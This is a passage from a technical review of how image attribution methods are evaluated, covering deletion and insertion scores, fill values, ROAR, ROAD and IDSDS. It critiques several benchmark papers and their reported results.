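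Image generators that fill the removed pixels with a plausible background can restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a model recognizes a husky by the snow around it. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it, and the generator fills the gap with more snow. The model's output hardly falls, so the correct map gets a bad score. Picard and colleagues also give an example in which the generator produces nearly the same picture from a scattered mask and a structured one, so both get the same deletion score.

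They propose computing a separate fill image for each network. The idea is to find an image for which all the activations in the penultimate layer are zero, so that only the bias of the last layer contributes to the logits. To keep the result similar to a photograph in its overall texture, they fix the strength r of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns lie:

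$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns frequencies and phases back into an image. The images produced for nine ImageNet models differ greatly from one another, and none looks like the black or grey square that a person would call empty.

This fill value removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training data. It is a reasonable candidate, but the evaluation covers only the two properties that Picard and colleagues designed the fill value to have. It doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is more accurate. Testing that would require a model whose important pixels are known. The optimization may also stop at an image whose activations are not quite zero. Deletion areas are also harder to compare between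 networks because each network gets its own fill image.

A simpler proposal, called symmetric relevance gain, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. Its inventors found that it made rankings more consistent across fill values. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 fill values, including some that remove much more information, and found the score as unstable as the two areas it combines.

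### A benchmark on three networks

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, presented at a 2026 CVPR workshop, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on three networks: ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and the image half of CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. They sampled 5,000 ImageNet validation images and scored only those the network classified correctly. They ran integrated gradients with a zero reference and 50 steps, and SmoothGrad with 25 noisy copies of each image (σ = 0.15).

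The table gives insertion AUC, where higher is better, followed by deletion AUC, where lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.187 / 0.086 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 / 0.083 | 0.406 / 0.142 | 0.360 / 0.067 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.320 / 0.055 | 0.404 / 0.143 | 0.298 / 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501 / 0.058 | 0.493 / 0.150 | 0.397 / 0.068 |
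| Grad-CAM | 0.630 / 0.165 | 0.525 / 0.138 | 0.384 / 0.248 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 / 0.056 | 0.257 / 0.163 | 0.173 / 0.093 |
| Integrated gradients, random directions | 0.149 / 0.082 | 0.240 / 0.169 | 0.165 / 0.106 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score. SmoothGrad's insertion score is three times the vanilla gradient's, but their deletion scores are almost the same. Guided backpropagation beats the vanilla gradient on both insertion and deletion even though it fails randomization, the same conflict Binder and colleagues found with occlusion. Guided IG, a version of integrated gradients that chooses its path based on the size of the gradients, has the best deletion scores on ResNet-50 (0.038) and ViT-Base (0.068).

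Insertion scores vary widely between images. On ResNet-50, the standard deviation is 0.19 for Grad-CAM and 0.23 for integrated gradients, so integrated gradients may well beat Grad-CAM on many images. The averages are much more precise. Over 5,000 images, a standard deviation of 0.23 gives a standard error of about 0.003, so chance in the choice of images can't explain the gap between the averages of 0.630 and 0.320.

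### Why smooth maps gain on insertion and lose on deletion

Kowsar and colleagues explain Grad-CAM's insertion score by the way its maps concentrate on the object. ImageNet objects usually fill one compact region, so a map that highlights this region restores the model's confidence faster than a sparse or noisy map does.

The arrangement of the restored pixels can matter a great deal, apart from whether the method picked the right ones. Restoring 5% of a 224 by 224 image brings back about 2,500 pixels. If they form a 50 by 50 square, a 3 by 3 convolutional filter has 2,304 positions where its whole window shows the original image. If they are scattered at random, the chance that any given window is complete is 0.05⁹, or about 2 in a trillion. The network can recognize an ear or an eye in the square, whereas the scattered pixels look like noise.

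Deletion favors scattered maps instead. Removing about 5% of the pixels as a 50 by 50 square affects about 5.5% of the 3 by 3 windows, while removing 5% at random affects 1 - 0.95⁹, or 37% of them. Deleting pixels in the order given by a scattered map therefore damages much of the image early, and the output falls even if those pixels were not important.

The bottom row of the table supports this. Kowsar and colleagues included integrated gradients along random directions as a lower bound, a method that should do worse than any serious one. On ResNet-50 it has the worst insertion score, but its deletion score (lower is better) is 0.082, half of Grad-CAM's 0.165. A deletion test that ranks this method above Grad-CAM is probably measuring damage to the image more than lost evidence.

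Isolated black pixels may matter less to a vision transformer, which processes each patch as a whole. On ViT-Base, Grad-CAM does beat the random-direction method on deletion, scoring 0.138 against 0.169. But CLIP is also a patch-based transformer, and Grad-CAM has the worst deletion score of any method on it, so the size of the damaged area can't be the whole explanation.

Møller and colleagues compared fill values on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Their score is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

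| Fill value | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both curves | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur for both curves | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Noise for both curves | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur for insertion, zero for deletion | 0.253 | 0.332 |

The ranking is stable across the first three rows, but integrated gradients overtakes RISE in the last row, which shows the combination Møller and colleagues use for their main results. They still describe the ranking as stable.

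The last row differs from the second only in the fill value for deletion. If the images and settings were otherwise the same, changing the fill from blur to black lowered the deletion area by 0.172 for integrated gradients but only 0.055 for RISE, which produces smoother maps. Integrated gradients produces speckled maps, so deleting pixels with black scatters dots across the photograph and adds many sharp edges. Scattered blurred pixels barely show. Tests such as ROAR, which retrains the model on the altered images, and ROAD, which fills the gaps more carefully, are designed to keep this kind of damage out of the score.

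### Average ranks and a column that counts twice

Kowsar and colleagues average each method's rank across six measures. These are the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, infidelity, sensitivity (how much a map changes when the image changes slightly), PIC, and AIC. PIC and AIC both restore the top-ranked regions to a blurred image and plot the result against the amount of information in the image. PIC plots the model's confidence relative to its confidence on the original image, while AIC plots only whether the predicted class is correct.

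In the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the PIC and AIC columns, including their standard deviations, are identical to three decimals for every method, network and dataset. The software probably computed one quantity twice, because a confidence and a yes-or-no answer should give different areas.

That quantity therefore counts twice in the average rank. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation has the best average rank at 3.83, followed by Grad-CAM at 4.50. If the duplicated measure is counted only once, guided backpropagation stays at 3.8, but Grad-CAM moves to 5.2, level with two other methods and behind integrated gradients with SmoothGrad at 5.0. Grad-CAM gained the most from the duplication because it ranks first on PIC.

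The infidelity ranks add more noise because the values are ranked from 1 to 11 even though they barely differ. On ResNet-50, all 11 lie between 0.075 and 0.090, with standard deviations near 0.18. Infidelity depends on a map's scale, and Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing infidelity, which may explain why the values are so close.

The main paper and its supplement also give different average ranks for the same ImageNet experiment. Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 is 2.67 in one and 4.50 in the other. On CLIP, SmoothGrad ranks first in the main paper, but the top method in the supplement is IG-IDGI, a version of integrated gradients that filters noise out of each step. The individual scores are therefore safer to use than the ranks.

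### Guided backpropagation on transformers

On ViT-Base and CLIP, guided backpropagation and the vanilla gradient have identical insertion and deletion scores. These transformers use GELU, a smoother function, instead of ReLU, so guided backpropagation reduces to the vanilla gradient, as it did on the object detector EfficientDet-D0. The two methods differ slightly in infidelity and sensitivity, by 0.002 each on ViT-Base, presumably because both measures use random noise.

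Vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation produce the same maps on CLIP, so any difference between their ranks there must come from noise or from how the software orders ties. In the main paper's ranking, vanilla gradient has an average rank of 5.83 on ImageNet and guided backpropagation has 7.50. Over all image types, they rank sixth and eighth. A gap of one or two places in this benchmark is therefore not evidence that one method is better than another.

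### Medical images

The ten medical datasets come from MedMNIST, a collection of small images that Kowsar and colleagues enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. On ResNet-50, a different method leads in almost every field. SmoothGrad does best on eye scans, with an average rank of 2.33, and guided backpropagation does best on skin images, with an average rank of 4.17. Grad-CAM comes last on CT scans, with an average rank of 7.78. But on the transformer, Grad-CAM leads on CT scans, eye scans and microscope images. On CLIP, occlusion leads on skin, microscope and ultrasound images.

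Kowsar and colleagues attribute these differences to the architecture, the training objective and the kind of image. The individual scores support a real drop for Grad-CAM on CT scans. With ResNet-50 on one set of abdominal organ scans, Grad-CAM has an insertion AUC of 0.316 and integrated gradients has 0.533, the reverse of their order on ImageNet. When the evidence is spread over the whole image, a coarse patch restores only part of it.

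Other medical results are less informative. On breast ultrasound, with 156 test images, ResNet-50 gives the vanilla gradient an insertion area of 0.855 and a deletion area of 0.915. The output stays high as the pixels disappear, probably because the network still assigns the filled images to the right class. On kidney tissue, the transformer's deletion areas for all 11 methods lie between 0.389 and 0.391, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the ranking is close to arbitrary.

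On two datasets, ResNet-50 put nearly all the test images into a single class, so PIC and AIC are exactly 0.500 for every method and two of the six ranks are tied. The comparison between natural and medical images also changes the transformer, since the supplement names a different one, MedViT-Base, for the medical datasets. Guided backpropagation and the gradient do differ on MedViT-Base.

Kowsar and colleagues use their ranks to write a selection guide, which makes Grad-CAM the default for ViT-Base and occlusion the default for CLIP on medical images. They also advise checking any choice on the network and images in question. The duplicated column and the conflicting ranks make the guide harder to defend than this advice.

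### Maps trained to score well

An attribution map can be optimized for its deletion or insertion score. Møller and colleagues do this with a method called Ra-NEM, which attaches a second network to the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The second network takes the classifier's internal activations as input and produces an attribution map in a single pass.

Their training method uses the fact that the insertion AUC is an average. It is the mean output over all values of k when only the k top-ranked pixels are visible. Choosing k at random and measuring the output once therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the area. For a map a and the class c that the classifier originally predicted, the loss is

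$$\ell(a)=-\,\Phi_c\big(\omega(x,\mathrm{top}_k(a+g))\big),$$

where $\Phi_c$ is the probability of that class, top_k selects the k highest-scored pixels, and ω fills in all the others. The vector g contains random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. Adding them to the scores before sorting amounts to drawing k pixels without replacement, with higher-scored pixels more likely to come first, so the training also tries out other orders.

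Selecting the top k is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient. Møller and colleagues used the hard selection in the forward pass and the gradient of a smooth threshold in the backward pass. They trained on 10,000 ImageNet images, with six values of k for each, and chose the fill at random from zeros, blur and noise.

A single ranking of features can't always give the best set of k features for every k. For example, if f = max(c, 2·min(a, b)), all three inputs equal 1 and the fill value is 0, the best single feature to show is c, which gives an output of 1, but the best pair is a and b, which gives 2. Starting with c produces the insertion outputs 0, 1, 1, 2, and starting with a and b produces 0, 0, 2, 2. Both curves have an area of exactly 1, so the two rankings get the same AUC even though they give quite different accounts of the model. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that real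 models probably break the assumption that the best set of k pixels always lies inside the best set of k + 1, and point out that any single heatmap relies on the same assumption.

The tests used 1,000 other images and four networks. The table gives the area under the insertion curve (starting from a blurred image) minus the area under the deletion curve (replacing pixels with zeros). The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomized network, averaged over the networks tested. Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with different channel weights.

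| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG-16 | ViT | Randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.016 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.389 | 0.311 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | -0.082 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | -0.017 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.051 |

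Ra-NEM has the highest score on three networks, although its leads over RISE on ResNet-50 and over integrated gradients on the transformer are not statistically significant. On VGG-16, it ranks fifth of the nine methods in the study. Training Ra-NEM's second network lowers the loss on average over many images, but the network predicts each new map without checking it against the classifier, and Møller and colleagues show cases where it highlights the wrong area. RISE instead runs the classifier on many masked copies of the image it is explaining, which takes thousands of times longer.

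A high score on a test is weaker evidence for a method trained on that test. Ra-NEM's training used the same fill values as the evaluation, so it may partly have learned how these classifiers respond to black or blurred pixels. Two results reduce this concern. On ConvNeXt, training with only one kind of fill lowered the score by no more than 0.018. Ra-NEM also changed the predicted class after removing fewer pixels than RISE, 17% versus 24% on ResNet-50 and 21% versus 44% on ConvNeXt. But that second test also replaces pixels with zeros in order of their scores, so it nearly repeats the deletion test.

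Møller and colleagues count the average randomization score of 0.051 as a pass. It is the mean of 0.091 on ResNet-50, -0.096 on ConvNeXt, 0.182 on VGG-16 and 0.029 on the transformer, each measured on 100 images. Averaging signed correlations can make a method look better than it is, because positive and negative scores cancel out. Grad-CAM++ averages -0.082, but its scores include 0.240 on ResNet-50 and -0.485 on VGG-16, where the random network's map is partly an inverted copy of the original.

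They also remark that Ra-NEM's pass is unsurprising, because the second network takes only the classifier's activations as input, not the image. Randomizing the classifier therefore scrambles the second network's input. This weakens their claim that the pass rules out a shortcut such as outlining the main object. A network trained to outline objects from the same activations would also receive scrambled input, and its maps would probably change just as much.

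## Removing pixels with retraining or careful filling

An image with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in a classifier's training set. If the classifier's output falls in a deletion test, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliarity of the altered image. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

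Researchers have tried to remove this effect by retraining the model (ROAR), by filling the gaps less conspicuously (ROAD), and by preparing the model in advance for a missing patch (IDSDS).

### ROAR: retraining on the altered images

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored t% of the pixels with the mean colour.
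3. Train a new network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set, and repeat for other values of t.

Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet, Food 101 (pictures of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), then trained five ResNet-50 networks on each altered dataset. Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should remove the information that identifies the class, so lower accuracy indicates a better map. Integrated gradients used a black reference and 25 steps, and the SmoothGrad variants averaged over 15 noisy copies of each image.

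The table gives the accuracy in percent after removing 90% of the pixels. The Sobel filter is an edge detector and doesn't use the model.

| Pixels ranked by | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random order | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Vanilla gradient | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.69 | 59.76 |
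| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad² | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all do worse than random removal. The same is true on ImageNet, where accuracy is 63.53% after random removal, 66.75% with the gradient, 68.20% with integrated gradients and 70.38% with guided backpropagation. Hooker and colleagues state that all three methods do worse than random at every removal level, but in their own figures guided backpropagation beats random removal on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels are removed, by between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points.

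This result applies to signed maps. Squaring a map before ranking its pixels, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, made all three methods slightly better than random.

### SmoothGrad and its squared variant get opposite verdicts

Plain SmoothGrad has the worst score in the table, while SmoothGrad² and VarGrad have by far the best. On ImageNet, accuracy falls to 11.09% with SmoothGrad² and 10.41% with VarGrad. Squaring alone brings only a small gain, so the large gain comes from squaring the gradients before averaging them, which stops positive and negative values from cancelling.

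VarGrad resembles SmoothGrad² because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Hooker and colleagues found that the square of the average is often small, so the two maps are nearly the same.

The names are easy to confuse, partly because the open-source code for SmoothGrad computes the squared version by default, according to Hooker and colleagues. The original SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe that version. Someone who runs the code with its default settings and cites the ROAR result for "SmoothGrad" will cite the wrong result.

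Plain SmoothGrad made maps worse when applied to the gradient and integrated gradients, but it improved guided backpropagation maps. For guided backpropagation, it lowered the accuracy at 90% removal from 70.38% to 64.93% on ImageNet and from 59.76% to 47.71% on Birdsnap.

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, "keep and retrain" (KAR), which keeps the highest-scored pixels and removes the rest, so high accuracy is good. They consider it a weak test because the methods' results are closer together. When plain SmoothGrad scored the pixels in Birdsnap, a network trained on only the top 10% reached 64.64% accuracy, and one trained on only the bottom 10% reached 65.02%. Keeping a random 10% gave about 38%. SmoothGrad is therefore among the best methods when the highest-scored pixels are kept and the worst when they are removed.

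The sign of the scores may explain this. The bottom 10% of a signed map contains the most negative pixels, not the ones closest to zero, and these may also lie on the bird. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) identifies this as a general problem in ROAR, where pixels with negative scores that overlap the object stay in the image and reveal the class. It proposes two modified tests, KEAR and |ROAR|. Ranking by absolute value would remove the negative pixels early, which fits the improvement that Hooker and colleagues got from squaring.

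### Two redundant pixels

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, while the attribution map explains the old one. A model with two pixels shows how much this can matter. Suppose that both pixels are 1 in every picture of a cat and 0 in every picture of a dog, and that the original model reads only the first:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1 .$$

It predicts "cat" if the output is above 0.5. The gradient is (1, 0), which correctly describes the model. With a fill value of 0.5 and equal numbers of cats and dogs, the accuracies are:

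| Pixels removed | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 100% |
| Second | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

Without retraining, removing the first pixel reduces the model's accuracy to chance, which correctly shows that the model depended on that pixel. In ROAR, the retrained model learns to use the second pixel instead, so accuracy doesn't drop. The false map (0, 1) gets the same ROAR score as the correct one.

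Adding a third pixel of pure noise makes the problem worse. The model ignores the second and third pixels, so a map that ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3 is no better than one that ranks them 1, 3, 2. After two removals, the first order leaves only noise, and retraining gives 50% accuracy. The second order leaves a perfect copy of the class, and retraining gives 100%. ROAR thus favours maps that include every copy of the evidence, even copies the model doesn't use.

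Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone, so they recommend removing pixels in several steps and looking for a sudden drop. Such a drop can reveal that the data contain redundant features, but not which of them the original model used. The researchers also argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. The three-pixel example is an exception, because removing a pixel that the original model didn't use lowers accuracy.

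Their own test on artificial data shows the same difference between the data and the model. It uses 16 features, generated as

$$x=\frac{a\,z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

where the class is the sign of z, and η and ε are noise. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry information about z. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the other 12 features first, calling this the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but ROAR showed no loss until 75% of the features were gone. They take this as evidence that retraining corrects a false alarm.

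The linear model does use those 12 features, however. The noise η is common to all 16 features, so the 12 uninformative ones help the model estimate it and subtract it. Up to a constant factor, the best weights are

$$w_i=a_i-d_i\,\frac{a\cdot d}{0.01+\lVert d\rVert^2}.$$

For the 12 features, a_i is 0, but the second term generally isn't. Removing them leaves the original model with noise it can no longer cancel, so much of the fall in accuracy is real. ROAR correctly finds that the features aren't needed to predict the class, but this doesn't show that the original model ignored them.

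*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on reference inputs, points out that ROAR evaluates a series of retrained models, so it reveals more about the key features of the dataset than about any one model. Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the change in the data. That is a good reason to use ROAR to find which pixels predict the class, but a weaker reason to use it to judge explanations of a particular network.

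### Compact regions and blurred maps

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad² and VarGrad remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image, but they did not settle why. Song, Cha and Seo tested whether removing pixels in a compact region is enough to improve the score in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). They used CUB-200, a set of bird pictures, to compare two ways of choosing which pixels to remove without a model. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

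| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing a rectangle gets a far better ROAR score than removing random pixels, although neither ranking contains any information about a model. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that networks can reconstruct a picture from scattered ones, but removing a rectangle removes all the neighbours too. Random pixels are therefore too easy a comparison for methods that remove compact regions, and a random rectangle of the same size would be fairer.

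Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps before ranking the pixels. They tested nine kinds of map on three datasets at three removal levels, and a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons. Only Grad-CAM's results were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

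They interpret the gains using the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If the blur uses only the map, it can't add information about the model, so a better ROAR score isn't proof of a more informative map. The theorem is correct, but a map can contain a lot of information and still rank the pixels badly. For example, multiplying every score by -1 preserves all the information but reverses the ranking. Blurring could also improve a ranking by averaging out noise in the gradient. The experiment with rectangles is stronger evidence because neither of its rankings contained any information.

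Results for Grad-CAM and SHAP-style methods, which the original ROAR study didn't test, fit this pattern. Khakzar and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM clearly beat most other methods, while integrated gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10 and reported that with DeepLIFT SHAP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better than these three methods and slightly better than InputIBA, the paper's own method. After smoothing, InputIBA performed about as well as Grad-CAM, so smoothness explains at least the gap between those two.

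*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAR, and ranks its method first because accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops to about 30% when half the pixels are removed. Blurring the competing maps to the same smoothness would show how much of this lead comes from the attribution scores rather than from smoothness.

### The shape of the removed region gives away the class

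Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task with two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good map marks the object, so ROAR removes it. The retrained network then classifies every image correctly from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

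To analyse this, Rong and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For two equally common classes, the information I (in bits) that an altered image x′ carries about the class C limits the best possible accuracy:

$$\frac{1+I}{2}\le \mathrm{accuracy}\le H_2^{-1}(1-I),$$

where H₂⁻¹ is the inverse of the entropy of a yes-or-no variable, taken between 0.5 and 1. Half a bit, for example, allows an accuracy between 75% and 89%. With M for the mask, the pattern of removed pixels, the information in the altered image splits into three terms:

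$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second if the mask is hard to recognize in the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same conspicuous colour, the mask is clearly visible and the third term is zero. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels then contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

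The effect is also large on real pictures. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks with no pixel values. With masks from integrated gradients plus SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, a second network could tell them from original pixels almost without error.

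This leakage may help explain why signed gradients do worse than random removal in ROAR. The retrained model can learn a lot about the class from a mask based on the object's position or outline, but nothing from a random mask.

### ROAD: interpolating the missing pixels

ROAD, "remove and debias", makes the mask harder to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

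$$x_{ij}=\frac16\sum_{\text{direct}}x+\frac1{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}}x .$$

The four direct neighbours, above, below and to either side, each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If some neighbours are missing too, each missing one gets its own equation, and the software solves the equations together. ROAD then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 so that a network can't recognize the filled pixels by their exact averages.

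Rong and colleagues tested eight methods: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad² and VarGrad. They used Spearman correlation to compare the rankings of these methods. The first two rows of the table show whether removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) ranks the methods the same way as removing the least relevant first (LeRF). The last two show whether retraining changes the ranking.

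| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, interpolation | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | -0.01 | 0.61 | -0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | -0.03 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

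On both datasets, filling removed pixels by interpolation gives similar rankings with and without retraining. Rong and colleagues therefore leave retraining out of ROAD, which cut the time for evaluating one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. ROAD also evaluates the original model, whereas ROAR evaluates retrained ones.

The claim that ROAD gives consistent rankings in both removal orders holds on CIFAR-10 but not on Food-101, where the correlation between the two rankings without retraining is -0.03, lower than with a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves lie close together on Food-101, so small differences can change the ranking. They also argue that the two orders may measure different abilities, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Even so, a user who reports only one order may get a ranking that the other doesn't support.

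The fill also changes how plain SmoothGrad ranks. When Rong and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with fixed-colour fill, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad came last of four variants in the MoRF order and first in the LeRF order, the same reversal that Hooker and colleagues found. With interpolation, it came first in both orders, followed by integrated gradients alone and then the SmoothGrad² and VarGrad versions. The scores that made SmoothGrad² look far better therefore don't carry over to this test, although the datasets also differ.

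The paper's summary is unclear about guided backpropagation because it lists the VarGrad version among both the best and worst methods. Judging by the accuracies, the SmoothGrad version seems to be the weak one. After ROAD removes the 10% of pixels that this version ranks highest, the model still classifies 74.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 67.7% for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad.

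Interpolation can restore the evidence that the test removed. In the example with two redundant pixels, suppose the pixels are neighbours and ROAD removes the first. Interpolation fills it with the value of the second plus a little noise, and the original model still answers correctly. ROAD would then miss the loss, as ROAR does, though for a different reason. Such near-copies are common in real pictures. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10.

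Compact regions also have an advantage here, because interpolation can recover a single missing pixel much better than the middle of a large hole. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more than in ROAR.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* uses ROAD in both orders, which at least shows any disagreement between them. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) replaces interpolation with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that fills the gaps with plausible content. The filled images look more natural, but the generator may restore the evidence that was removed, the problem that Picard and colleagues described. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* adds that experimenters who use a generator lose precise control over what they change.

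### IDSDS: one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both unfamiliar images and leaking masks by making the removal independent of the attribution map. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) divides each image into a grid of 16 patches and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the training images, with one randomly chosen patch set to zero in half of them.
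2. Compute an attribution map for each test image and add up the scores within each patch.
3. Delete one patch at a time and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 16 patch scores and the 16 falls, and average it over all test images.

If s is the list of patch scores and Δ the list of falls for an image, the result for N images is

$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho(s_n,\Delta_n).$$

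Because the deleted patch is chosen at random during training, the mask contains no information about the class, and the leakage term I(C; M) is zero. One fine-tuned model works for all the attribution methods, whereas ROAR needs new models for each method. The attribution maps and the logit drops also come from the same model.

The fine-tuned model differs slightly from the original. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 changed its accuracy from 76.12% to 76.92%. The two versions' probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. With the most damaging patch deleted from each image, accuracy rose from 41.94% before fine-tuning to 53.97% after it, so part of the original drop in accuracy came from the model's unfamiliarity with images that have missing patches.

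IDSDS can still miss redundant evidence, because fine-tuning with missing patches encourages the model to learn to use other patches in their place. In the two-pixel example, if each pixel is a patch, the fine-tuned model would learn to use the second pixel whenever the first is missing. Deleting either one alone would then make no difference, and both would be scored as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test ignores combinations of patches, and argue that any explanation has to simplify the model somewhere.

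### What IDSDS found about the methods

On a ResNet-50, integrated gradients with a uniform random noise reference scored highest, at 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, integrated gradients with a zero reference 0.196, RISE 0.131 and the absolute gradient 0.127. These scores are low, since the maximum is 1. For a single image with 16 patches, a meaningless map gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the best method's average is no larger than chance variation on one image. Averaging over 50,000 images reduces that standard deviation to about 0.001, so the differences between methods are still reliable.

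The zero reference's loss is surprising, because the deleted patches are filled with zeros, and on a linear model the best reference matches the fill. In this deep network, matching the fill was evidently not enough to make it the best reference.

Fine-tuning the model changes which method ranks first. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM came first in the same test with 0.342, ahead of integrated gradients with the noise reference at 0.261. The full rankings with and without fine-tuning are still similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

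Hesse and colleagues also compared signed and absolute scores:

| Method | Signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, noise reference | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | -0.005 | 0.065 |

The table supports the paper's conclusion that absolute values hurt the better methods. The conference poster by Hesse and colleagues says more broadly that absolute values impair performance, although they improve it in three of the table's five rows.

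ROAR and IDSDS give conflicting results on signs for integrated gradients because they measure different things. IDSDS measures whether the logit of one class rises or falls. If a patch is evidence against the class, deleting it raises the logit, and only a signed map can predict that. ROAR measures whether a new network can still distinguish the classes, and evidence against a class is as useful for that as evidence for it.

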